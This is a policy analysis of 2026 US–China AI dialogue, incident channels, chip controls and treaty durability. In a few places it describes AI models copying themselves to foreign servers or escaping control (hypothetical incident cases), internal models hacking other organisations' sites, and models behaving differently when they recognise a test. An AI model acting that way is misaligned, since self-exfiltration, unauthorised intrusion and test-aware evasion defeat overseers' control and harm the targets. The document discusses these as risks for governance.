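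The passages are otherwise almost identical, so officials probably negotiated the wording. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), though the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly cosmetic, because the Trump administration applies its term to all AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, and an official who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel excluded today's models.

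The difference in dates matters more. "In November" means a meeting that month, while "by November" could also cover an earlier one.

Neither text commits either country to limit or test anything. Wang Yi went a little further than the published agreement, which promises only an exchange of views and a channel. He said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still saw value in the new working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating.

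The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Neither government has explained how the AI channel would relate to the military ones. If an autonomous drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, for example, officials might not know which channel to use.

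### An incident channel without rules

Nearly eight weeks after the Washington summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what information each side would provide. By comparison, the US–Soviet hotline agreement of 1963 specified the circuits and equipment, and the link opened ten weeks after the signing.

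The two governments will find it difficult to agree on what to report, because the incidents that most need reporting could also embarrass the government that reports them or expose its secrets. Four hypothetical cases show the problem.

| Event | Reason to report it | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to servers abroad | The other country may be able to shut it down | The report reveals poor security |
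| Criminals use a country's model to attack foreign banks | The government can show that it was not responsible | The other side may demand curbs on the company |
| Thieves steal a powerful model | Both countries could become targets | The other government may be behind the theft |
| A test reveals a dangerous ability before release | The other country can prepare its defences | The report reveals how advanced the model is |

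Each government would also need to learn of an incident before it could report it. In May Bessent stressed that American companies' cooperation with the government had been voluntary, Geopolitechs reported. A US promise to warn China within hours would mean little if a company could wait weeks before telling Washington. A 2025 California law gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents. The two sets of rules cover different events, but a shared deadline would have to reconcile very different time limits.

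Who staffs the channel will affect how useful it is. Treasury officials could pass a message to Bessent quickly but could not judge whether a report of a model escaping its developer's control was plausible. Engineers from a testing institute could, but they might need permission before telling a rival government anything. An alert also achieves little if the receiving government does not answer, as American officials found when they called Beijing after the 2001 collision.

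Chinese negotiators seem to have thought about these questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), from a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, cites a person involved on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The article lists three possible subjects:

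- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report;
- how to give China a full part in AI discussions and let more countries be heard.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that without reports there would be no record of past cases, and regulators could not learn how such risks develop. It also quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thought the US federal government might move slowly and that California could try out cooperation first.

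### Bessent's agenda

Bessent described the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, he said, but he warned against illusions about their differences.

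Bessent and the Chinese source both wanted a working alert channel. Bessent put more weight on sharing good practice, which leaves each government free to ignore what it hears. The Chinese source wanted agreed definitions first and some consequence for failing to report. Those terms would make the channel more reliable if both sides accepted them, but they would also give each government a new violation to accuse the other of.

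In the same speech, Bessent listed the AI dialogue alongside new trade and investment boards as results of the presidents' frequent meetings (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). The presidents' support helped restart the talks, but it also makes the talks depend on the two of them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as their three-way nuclear declaration with Vladimir Putin. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

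Bessent described the commitment in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. Suppose a commander sends out a drone, which then selects and attacks a single truck on its own. That would break the first version but might be allowed under the other two, because a human launched the operation and one truck is not a major action. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who approves fifty targets in a minute.

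The Chinese accounts do not confirm the agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was Xi's own appeal, not a joint commitment, and it did not mention the armed forces. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account does not mention military decisions either, but it adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", and that the two sides would draw up an action plan for the relationship.

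Trump and Xi may still have reached the understanding that Bessent described. Official summaries leave things out, and Xi's words are compatible with it. But the evidence for it is an American official's television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Nine months before Shenzhen, both countries had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 others endorsed at a conference in Spain. If they now accept human involvement as a general rule, their positions have shifted somewhat, but neither has signed a text that shows how much.

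### Did the November session take place?

No public evidence shows that the session took place in November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, and a week later the session was still pending. The Chinese accounts of 19 November do not report one. On 24 November a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials could have met quietly in the last week of November, but both governments had publicized the session in advance and had good reason to announce it.

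The published agreement does not specify who must take part in the promised exchange, so the White House could argue that Trump and Xi's conversation counted. But that conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan, drugs and online fraud, so the presidents are very unlikely to have agreed on what counts as an AI incident.

Officials agreed to a second round of the Geneva dialogue but never arranged it, and the dialogue ended without any formal decision to stop it. If the November date is missed and no new one is set, that would be an early sign that talks are ending the same way. A delay of a few weeks would not mean much on its own.

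### Chips, a scandal and global rules

The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the summit. Chinese companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres abroad that had them. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted to restrict this. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

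The rule could slow Chinese AI considerably. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. By early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

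Chip controls had dominated the Chinese complaints in Geneva, but this time Xi went ahead with the meeting. He had several reasons to, since China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the two countries had not finished a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Xi's choice resembles the Soviet decision to receive Nixon in 1972 after the mining of Haiphong. It is weaker evidence about the AI dialogue, because the officials' session may not have taken place. According to ChinaFile, the Trump administration had also delayed announcing a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan. The new dialogue has therefore not yet faced the kind of dispute that has most often led China to cut contact.

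Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over how strict chip controls should be.

The two governments also disagree about rules for the rest of the world. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and described the technology as "almost completely good" with some bad elements (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same summit (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

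When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 16 November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI. She said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed circles, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian.

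A dialogue in which the two governments only exchange views suits both their positions, because it does not bind Trump to any rules or stop China from promoting the UN. Trump would find it harder to accept the Chinese idea of involving more countries.

Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington to test that goodwill. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress in the midterms. In Miami the presidents will probably have to decide on the tariff cuts and whether to extend the trade truce, which would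 draw their attention away from the AI dialogue.

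## Whether AI talks can be kept apart from the wider rivalry

American and Chinese officials restarted their AI talks inside their trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the September session was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which also deals with tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless describes AI safety as separate from the rivalry. On 20 November he said competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on military AI. In the same interview he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

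Experts disagree about whether AI talks can be separated from the wider rivalry. The answer depends largely on what the talks are for. Two governments can exchange advice about testing without settling who leads in AI, but they can hardly agree to slow down AI development without addressing that question.

### An exchange with nothing to trade

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments. The experts would discuss a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers before releasing a model and how it reduces them. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure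 on China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify.

Neither government would offer anything in return for what it heard. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "parallel" action, in which each side adopts a safety measure for its own reasons and not because the other has promised to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander give the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, since each country wanted the policy anyway.

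Parallel action has a clear advantage in a crisis because American companies would still have their own reasons to test their models if China walked out of the talks. But a government that loses little by ending the meetings can also more readily cancel them to show its anger, as Washington did with civil space cooperation in 1982.

Even some people who want tighter chip controls, such as former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, want to keep chips off the agenda. McGuire also wants the dialogue to deal only with safety. China may not agree to these limits. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva meeting drifted into politics and trade partly because the United States sent technical specialists while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They want each country to send both senior officials and experts. That would help, but the Chinese team in Geneva also included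 people from the science and industry ministries, and greater technical expertise would not have removed China's grievance about chips.

At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested that the experts could compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and ways of building sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during testing. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

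R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, recommends talking to China but signing nothing. It cites Japan, which abandoned the interwar naval limits in 1934 after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union, which secretly broke the biological weapons ban. AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage, so an agreement could restrain honest countries without stopping dishonest ones.

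The biological weapons example is weaker than it looks because the United States had given up these weapons before the ban. R Street also praises the Cold War hotline as a model for AI talks, but the hotline was based on a signed agreement, and an AI incident channel needs written rules too. R Street's warning applies better to agreements that limit what a country may build than to agreements on how officials should contact each other.

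Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggested a written agreement of the second kind, modeled on a 1971 US–Soviet accord on nuclear accidents that also covered warnings of planned missile launches. The United States and China would tell each other about AI accidents, and could also give notice of major training runs or new military systems that use AI. Notice of training runs would be the hardest part to accept, because it would show how advanced a company's AI was.

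### Slowing down together

Some American experts think exchanging advice falls far short of what is needed. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The two companies paused training of their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not define how the pacing would work.

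The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the two governments to begin discussing this in September. It argues that they need a shared interest, not trust. An AI system out of human control could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. The party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American lab in a hurry than from a Chinese one, so it has good reason to ask what Washington is doing about the danger. The think tank suggested five results to aim for:

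- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a declaration that both sides should publish their research on keeping AI under control;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The September summit produced an incident channel, which resembles the first, but the published texts do not mention pacing.

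Others want firmer limits. MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire as saying the talks should aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. In a scenario called Plan A, the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, though Kimmel calls such scenarios "wide-eyed".

On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He might answer differently if China offered to slow down, though he might also find another objection. A pause would also depend on how quickly each country could catch the other cheating. Suppose a country that secretly resumed training would need nine months to gain a lead that mattered. A rival that noticed after three months could resume as well and lose little, but one that noticed only after a year would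 be too late. Methods for checking how a country uses its AI chips are still at an early stage, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

But if the two countries ever agreed on a limit, it might survive a crisis better than an exchange of advice would, as the SALT II ceilings survived the invasion of Afghanistan. A government that valued its rival's restraint on AI would be more reluctant to walk out over Taiwan.

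### Suspicion on both sides

Chinese commentators often treat American talk of AI safety as part of an effort to hold China back. Kimmel cites a state media article that accused Washington of conflating safety with a geopolitical blockade. According to the Center for American Progress, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for discussion shortly before the September talks. The two sides had to distinguish a genuine security threat from technological competition, and the United States had to show that any rules would apply equally to its own companies.

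When the leading country proposes that both stop where they are, the other has reason to distrust the offer, because the deal would preserve the leader's advantage. Kimmel thinks China could see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise, and compares this with China's refusal to negotiate nuclear limits while it has far fewer warheads than the United States. The weaker side may see even a request for information as spying.

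This objection is strong against a freeze but weaker against a discussion of how terrorists might misuse a model, since a Chinese company would lose little if its government learned more about such misuse. American companies also face more constraints than the CCTV post implied. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it has not imposed similar limits on Chinese open models. Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

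American critics have the opposite worry. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign limits and then cheat, while American courts and regulators hold American companies to them. They add that China trails in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They also doubt that inspectors could verify much, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon. (A footnote says that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification argument.)

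Dodge and Hochberg agree with Kimmel that China is behind, but they reach the opposite conclusion about what China wants. China's behaviour on nuclear weapons fits Kimmel's account better, because a country that planned to sign limits and cheat would hardly have spent years refusing to discuss them. Dodge and Hochberg also compare China with the Soviet Union, which they say exploited nuclear arms control in the same way. The Soviet Union did break some agreements, but under the INF Treaty it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

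Another American complaint is that China uses long negotiations to delay American action. The recent evidence is mixed. The AI dialogue did not stop the Commerce Department from tightening its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The critics have a better case on Taiwan, where Trump has held up a large arms package and called arms sales a "very good negotiating chip", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. But that delay seems to owe more to the presidents' overall relationship than to anything China has offered on AI.

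### Thirteen people rate twelve topics

In September 2026 Kimmel published a survey of 13 people on which topics for talks could survive these tensions. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six came from the AI safety field and from Track II talks, in which experts from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. Each rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and on value in reducing serious risks.

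Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they differed on whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of working. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed a statement. The other was using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries use. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

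Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- safeguards on models against biological misuse;
- dangers from non-state actors, such as terrorists;
- a renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

Of these, the former officials gave only nuclear risk a better than even chance of success. The other three must have ranked high because of their importance or the Track II group's optimism. A topic can get a high combined score despite a poor chance of success. A topic rated 5 for value and 2 for feasibility has the same average as one rated 3.5 for both, but a negotiator would probably prefer the second for a first meeting.

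Kimmel found the thirteen participants through professional contacts and referrals, and thirteen people chosen this way can't show what experts in general believe. In groups this small, one person changing a rating from 2 to 5 would raise the average by almost half a point. The former officials were all American, so their ratings are only American estimates of what Beijing would accept.

The gap between the groups is still informative because it probably reflects their different experiences. The former officials had watched talks with China fail over issues unrelated to the topic of the talks. The Track II participants had spent their time with Chinese experts who wanted to discuss AI safety. Each group may have overestimated how typical its own meetings were.

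### What rivals could share safely

Bucknall and colleagues consider the choice of topics from the technical side and identify four ways joint work on safety could backfire. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. The first can happen because some safety methods also improve performance. For example, companies train models on human ratings of their answers partly to make them behave better, but this training also makes them more useful.

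They then apply these four tests to areas where governments and researchers have begun to cooperate or have proposed it.

| Area | What the two countries might do | A main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Design ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a company used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agree what counts as an AI incident and what to report | A government promotes standards that favour its own companies |
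| Infrastructure | Build shared software or computing facilities for safety research | A partner uses them to build more powerful AI |
| Evaluations | Test models together for dangerous abilities | Tests related to weapons reveal national secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols to be less difficult than the other two. Verification research can be limited to confirming claims that both sides already know about. Protocols mostly record existing knowledge, so neither country has to share much that is new.

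Rivals can design a verification method together more easily than they can use it. American and Chinese researchers could jointly develop a computing meter, publish the code and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Sending inspectors into a data centre to read the meter would be much harder, because they might also learn about the centre's equipment and security. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with military bases. But the design work can come first. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet specialists worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits, which helped later arms control negotiations.

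Kimmel's respondents ranked weapons-related misuse highly, but testing a model for that ability can expose the knowledge governments most want to hide. The United States and China might agree that every developer should test whether its models can help with biological weapons. They might also compare how they organise the tests, without sharing the questions or the dangerous answers. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would probably have to work this way.

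The Center for American Progress's proposal to publish research on controlling AI faces a similar difficulty. The think tank argues that American labs might gain from publishing their research even if Chinese labs did not publish theirs, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer. That seems right for a method that only makes a model easier to control, but a method that also made the model more capable would help China build more capable models too.

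All 22 researchers behind the study list Western affiliations, so Chinese specialists might judge the dangers differently. For instance, an American researcher may consider a method for measuring chip use harmless, while a Chinese researcher may see it as a tool for enforcing export controls.

### What unofficial talks can do

Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. One of the best known is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Scientists at its 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Participants at a later meeting, in Venice, singled out verification research as a possible area for cooperation.

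Ordinary research also connects the two countries. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argued in August 2024 that politics would limit the official dialogue and that unofficial channels could achieve much more. The official dialogue then stopped for two years. In unofficial talks, Chinese and Western scientists have shown that they can agree on what worries them, but it is hard to trace any government decision to those talks. Experts called for an AI hotline well before Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel, but officials could easily have thought of that themselves, since both countries already have hotlines for other purposes.

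Track II talks probably help most by keeping people in touch when officials stop meeting, as private American membership of IIASA did in the 1980s. But unofficial experts cannot promise that a government will report an incident or answer a call. China Daily reported that Chan stressed at Brookings that official talks matter because they bring a "green light from the top in China". Kimmel recommends that the two governments draw more on the unofficial dialogues by telling experts what officials need to know and asking for public comments before each round.

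### A Taiwan arms sale a week before the talks

In January 2026, Congress informally cleared an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion. By early November, the White House had not sent the formal notification that the sale requires. The package would be the largest American arms sale to Taiwan, ahead of an $11 billion sale from December 2025, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026).

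Suppose the White House notifies Congress a week before American and Chinese officials are due to discuss AI. China's response would probably depend on what kind of meeting was planned.

A presidential summit would be in serious danger. Beijing reportedly warned in September that it would call off Xi's visit to Washington if the United States approved the package. The report gives no firm source, but the threat is plausible, since Xi would look weak if he appeared friendly with Trump a week after the biggest Taiwan arms sale ever. A longer gap between the sale and the summit would help. The earlier $11 billion package did not prevent Trump's visit to Beijing five months later. Leaders can also repair a break quickly once they want to, and several past suspensions ended around a presidential summit.

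Talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng might be less vulnerable than a summit to a dispute over Taiwan, because they belong to the trade negotiations. None of the eight countermeasures China announced after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan affected trade talks. China also has a reason to keep these talks going now, because the tariff truce is close to expiring. The session could therefore go ahead with AI still on the agenda, or He Lifeng could drop AI and discuss only tariffs. Being part of the trade negotiations also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs or chips.

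**A technical working group.** China would probably postpone a meeting of specialists, as it halted the nuclear talks in 2024 over earlier arms sales. It could show its anger this way without risking a summit or the tariff truce. The annual defence talks of December 2011 are an encouraging exception, because they went ahead despite a large arms package for Taiwan.

The delay could be long. Past breaks lasted a median of 14 months, long enough for a group that meets every three months to miss five meetings. The damage would depend on what the group was doing. If it only compared testing methods, each country could carry on testing alone. If it was still working out what counts as an AI incident, the incident channel might have no agreed rules until the group resumed, so writing those rules first might be wise. Running the group through testing institutes instead of diplomats could also help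 a little, since joint research under the science agreement continued through several crises that stopped military talks.

**An incident line.** China would probably keep the line open, but it might not answer. Suppose that two days after the sale, an American company discovers that one of its models has copied itself onto servers in China. The US government sends a warning. Beijing has an interest in finding the copies, but an official there may hesitate to respond that week without a superior's approval.

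China has refused calls when it blamed the United States for the incident, but the military line seems to have worked in autumn 2020, when there had been no such incident. An escaped American model would fall between these cases, because China might be angry about Taiwan and also suspect that the escape was deliberate.

A written alert would have a better chance than a phone call between ministers. Duty officers could have standing permission to acknowledge it and pass the technical details to the people who defend Chinese networks, so no senior figure would have to be seen taking an American call. Russia kept sending notices of its missile launches after it suspended New START, and those also required no conversation. The two governments would have to agree on this procedure before the crisis, which is another reason for the working group to start with it.

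Washington could avoid the problem by announcing the sale after the session. A delay of two weeks would do Taiwan little harm. But Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) reported that analysts were already saying in September that Washington might hold off because Trump and Xi had two more meetings planned that year. Regular AI sessions would give Washington more dates to avoid.

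Delaying the sale also carries risks. The German Marshall Fund argues that China takes the current delay as proof that it has a say in the timing of American arms sales, and that the longer the delay lasts, the angrier China will be when the sale goes through. The Fund recommends sending the package to Congress in stages, starting with a small one. That might also disrupt the AI talks less than a single $14 billion announcement, although China has objected to much smaller sales.

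## How far the record of treaties can predict the fate of AI agreements

Past treaties can be a misleading guide to whether an AI agreement would last. Most of the famous arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended, but these cases are few and unusual. Scholars who count treaties more broadly find that states seldom leave them, but their counts exclude two-party agreements, the kind that the United States and China are most likely to make.

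### How often states leave

Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, about one for every 21 of the 32,021 ratifications in the same period. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member through withdrawal.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt finds an even lower rate of 572 exits against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, or one for every 130. The rate is lower partly because Schmidt counts only cases in which one state leaves while the others stay bound, whereas Helfer's total includes administrative exits, such as when a state drops an old labour convention on ratifying its replacement.

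States rarely leave international organisations either. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Governments carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of the countries that left came back later. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

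Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a country is more likely to withdraw when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members or when its power is declining. A declining state expects to have less leverage later, so it has reason to press its demands now, while a rising one can wait. The researchers found no systematic link between withdrawal and nationalist or populist governments. These tendencies only weakly predict what happens in a single case. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* notes that many countries stay in even when their preferences have diverged enough to predict withdrawal, and the United States left the ABM Treaty near the height of its power.

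None of these counts was designed for two-party treaties like the ABM Treaty or New START. Helfer left out such treaties, for which the UN records many more withdrawals. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied only organisations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings. This matters because a two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, whereas an organisation usually carries on. The United States could return to UNESCO, for example, because the organisation had survived its exit. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that there is any general link between one member's exit and an organisation's end.

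The counts also cover only formal withdrawal. They therefore exclude the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention through Biopreparat, Russia's suspension of New START, and the long silence after the Geneva AI talks.

Averages over a century also hide the years when exits were most common. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports peaks around world wars and other upheavals. A low average is therefore least reassuring in a crisis, when an AI agreement would be under the most strain.

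### The treaties people study

*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that nearly 200,000 international agreements and amendments are in force and that most observers watch only a small fraction of them. An agreement that works for forty years may never attract the books and congressional hearings that follow the collapse of a missile treaty.

Suppose states sign 100 agreements and 10 collapse. Historians write about 8 of the 10 failures but only 9 of the 90 survivors. Someone who read all 17 histories would conclude that 47% of agreements collapse, when the true figure is 10%.

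The large counts have the opposite bias, because governments mostly agree to do what they already intend to do. Some scholars whom Schmidt cites go further and argue that treaties have little effect of their own, because states join when their interests agree and leave when those interests change. On that view, a treaty's survival is poor evidence that it could withstand pressure. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons may last for decades, but neither government is known to have wanted to give up that control, so the statement's survival would be little evidence that a promise to forgo a powerful AI model would last. The demanding nuclear treaties are a better comparison for such a promise, even though there are few of them.

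Schmidt's results suggest that leaving a treaty itself somewhat reduces later cooperation. In the seven years after a state left, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it, while states outside the treaty showed no similar change. At that rate, a partner that would have joined 25 new agreements with the departing state would join 23 instead. That is a real loss, but it would hardly stop a government that thought a treaty endangered its security.

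Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements to avoid studying only famous cases. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she reports that 70% let a member withdraw and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state set aside an obligation without leaving. Most also had a fixed term. Only 13 agreements had none of these three provisions. The ABM Treaty's exit clause was therefore ordinary and does not explain why the treaty ended.

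Helfer argues that an easy exit encourages cautious states to sign a treaty, and perhaps to promise more, but gives their partners less reason to invest in it because it may not last. Negotiators seem to take this into account. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports that Koremenos found longer notice periods where states had a stronger incentive to cheat. Six months' notice was enough for missile defences, which take years to build, but it might be too short for an AI limit, since a company with the chips already installed could train a new model in that time.

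An agreement's legal form may also affect how long it lasts. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* finds that American agreements made as treaties, which need the Senate's consent, last longer than those a president makes alone. Nyarko attributes this to the political cost of getting that consent. Presidents may also reserve treaties for the promises they most expect to keep, so sending a shaky AI deal to the Senate would not necessarily make it last longer.

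### Where AI stands among military technologies

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features determine how much this hinders arms control.

The first feature is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by the physical objects, how engineers develop them, where states deploy them and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. The second feature, which they call integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access to catch cheating when military and civilian versions look alike, and each visit exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into a "dead zone", where the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman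 described is at its worst.

They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which gives 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Example | Episodes | Some agreement reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Warships | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Nuclear technology | 6 | 3 |
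| Hard to tell apart | High | Cyber weapons | 5 | 1 |

The pattern is striking, though victors imposed three of the sixteen agreements in the second row on defeated powers. The only agreement in the last row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Some of the sorting depended on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe gave chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores, judging that both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and that the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. But they put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the easier group above it, and each placement fits the outcome. Moving either one would not erase the pattern. However, the ban on chemical weapons has intrusive inspections, so a large civilian industry does not always rule out such inspections.

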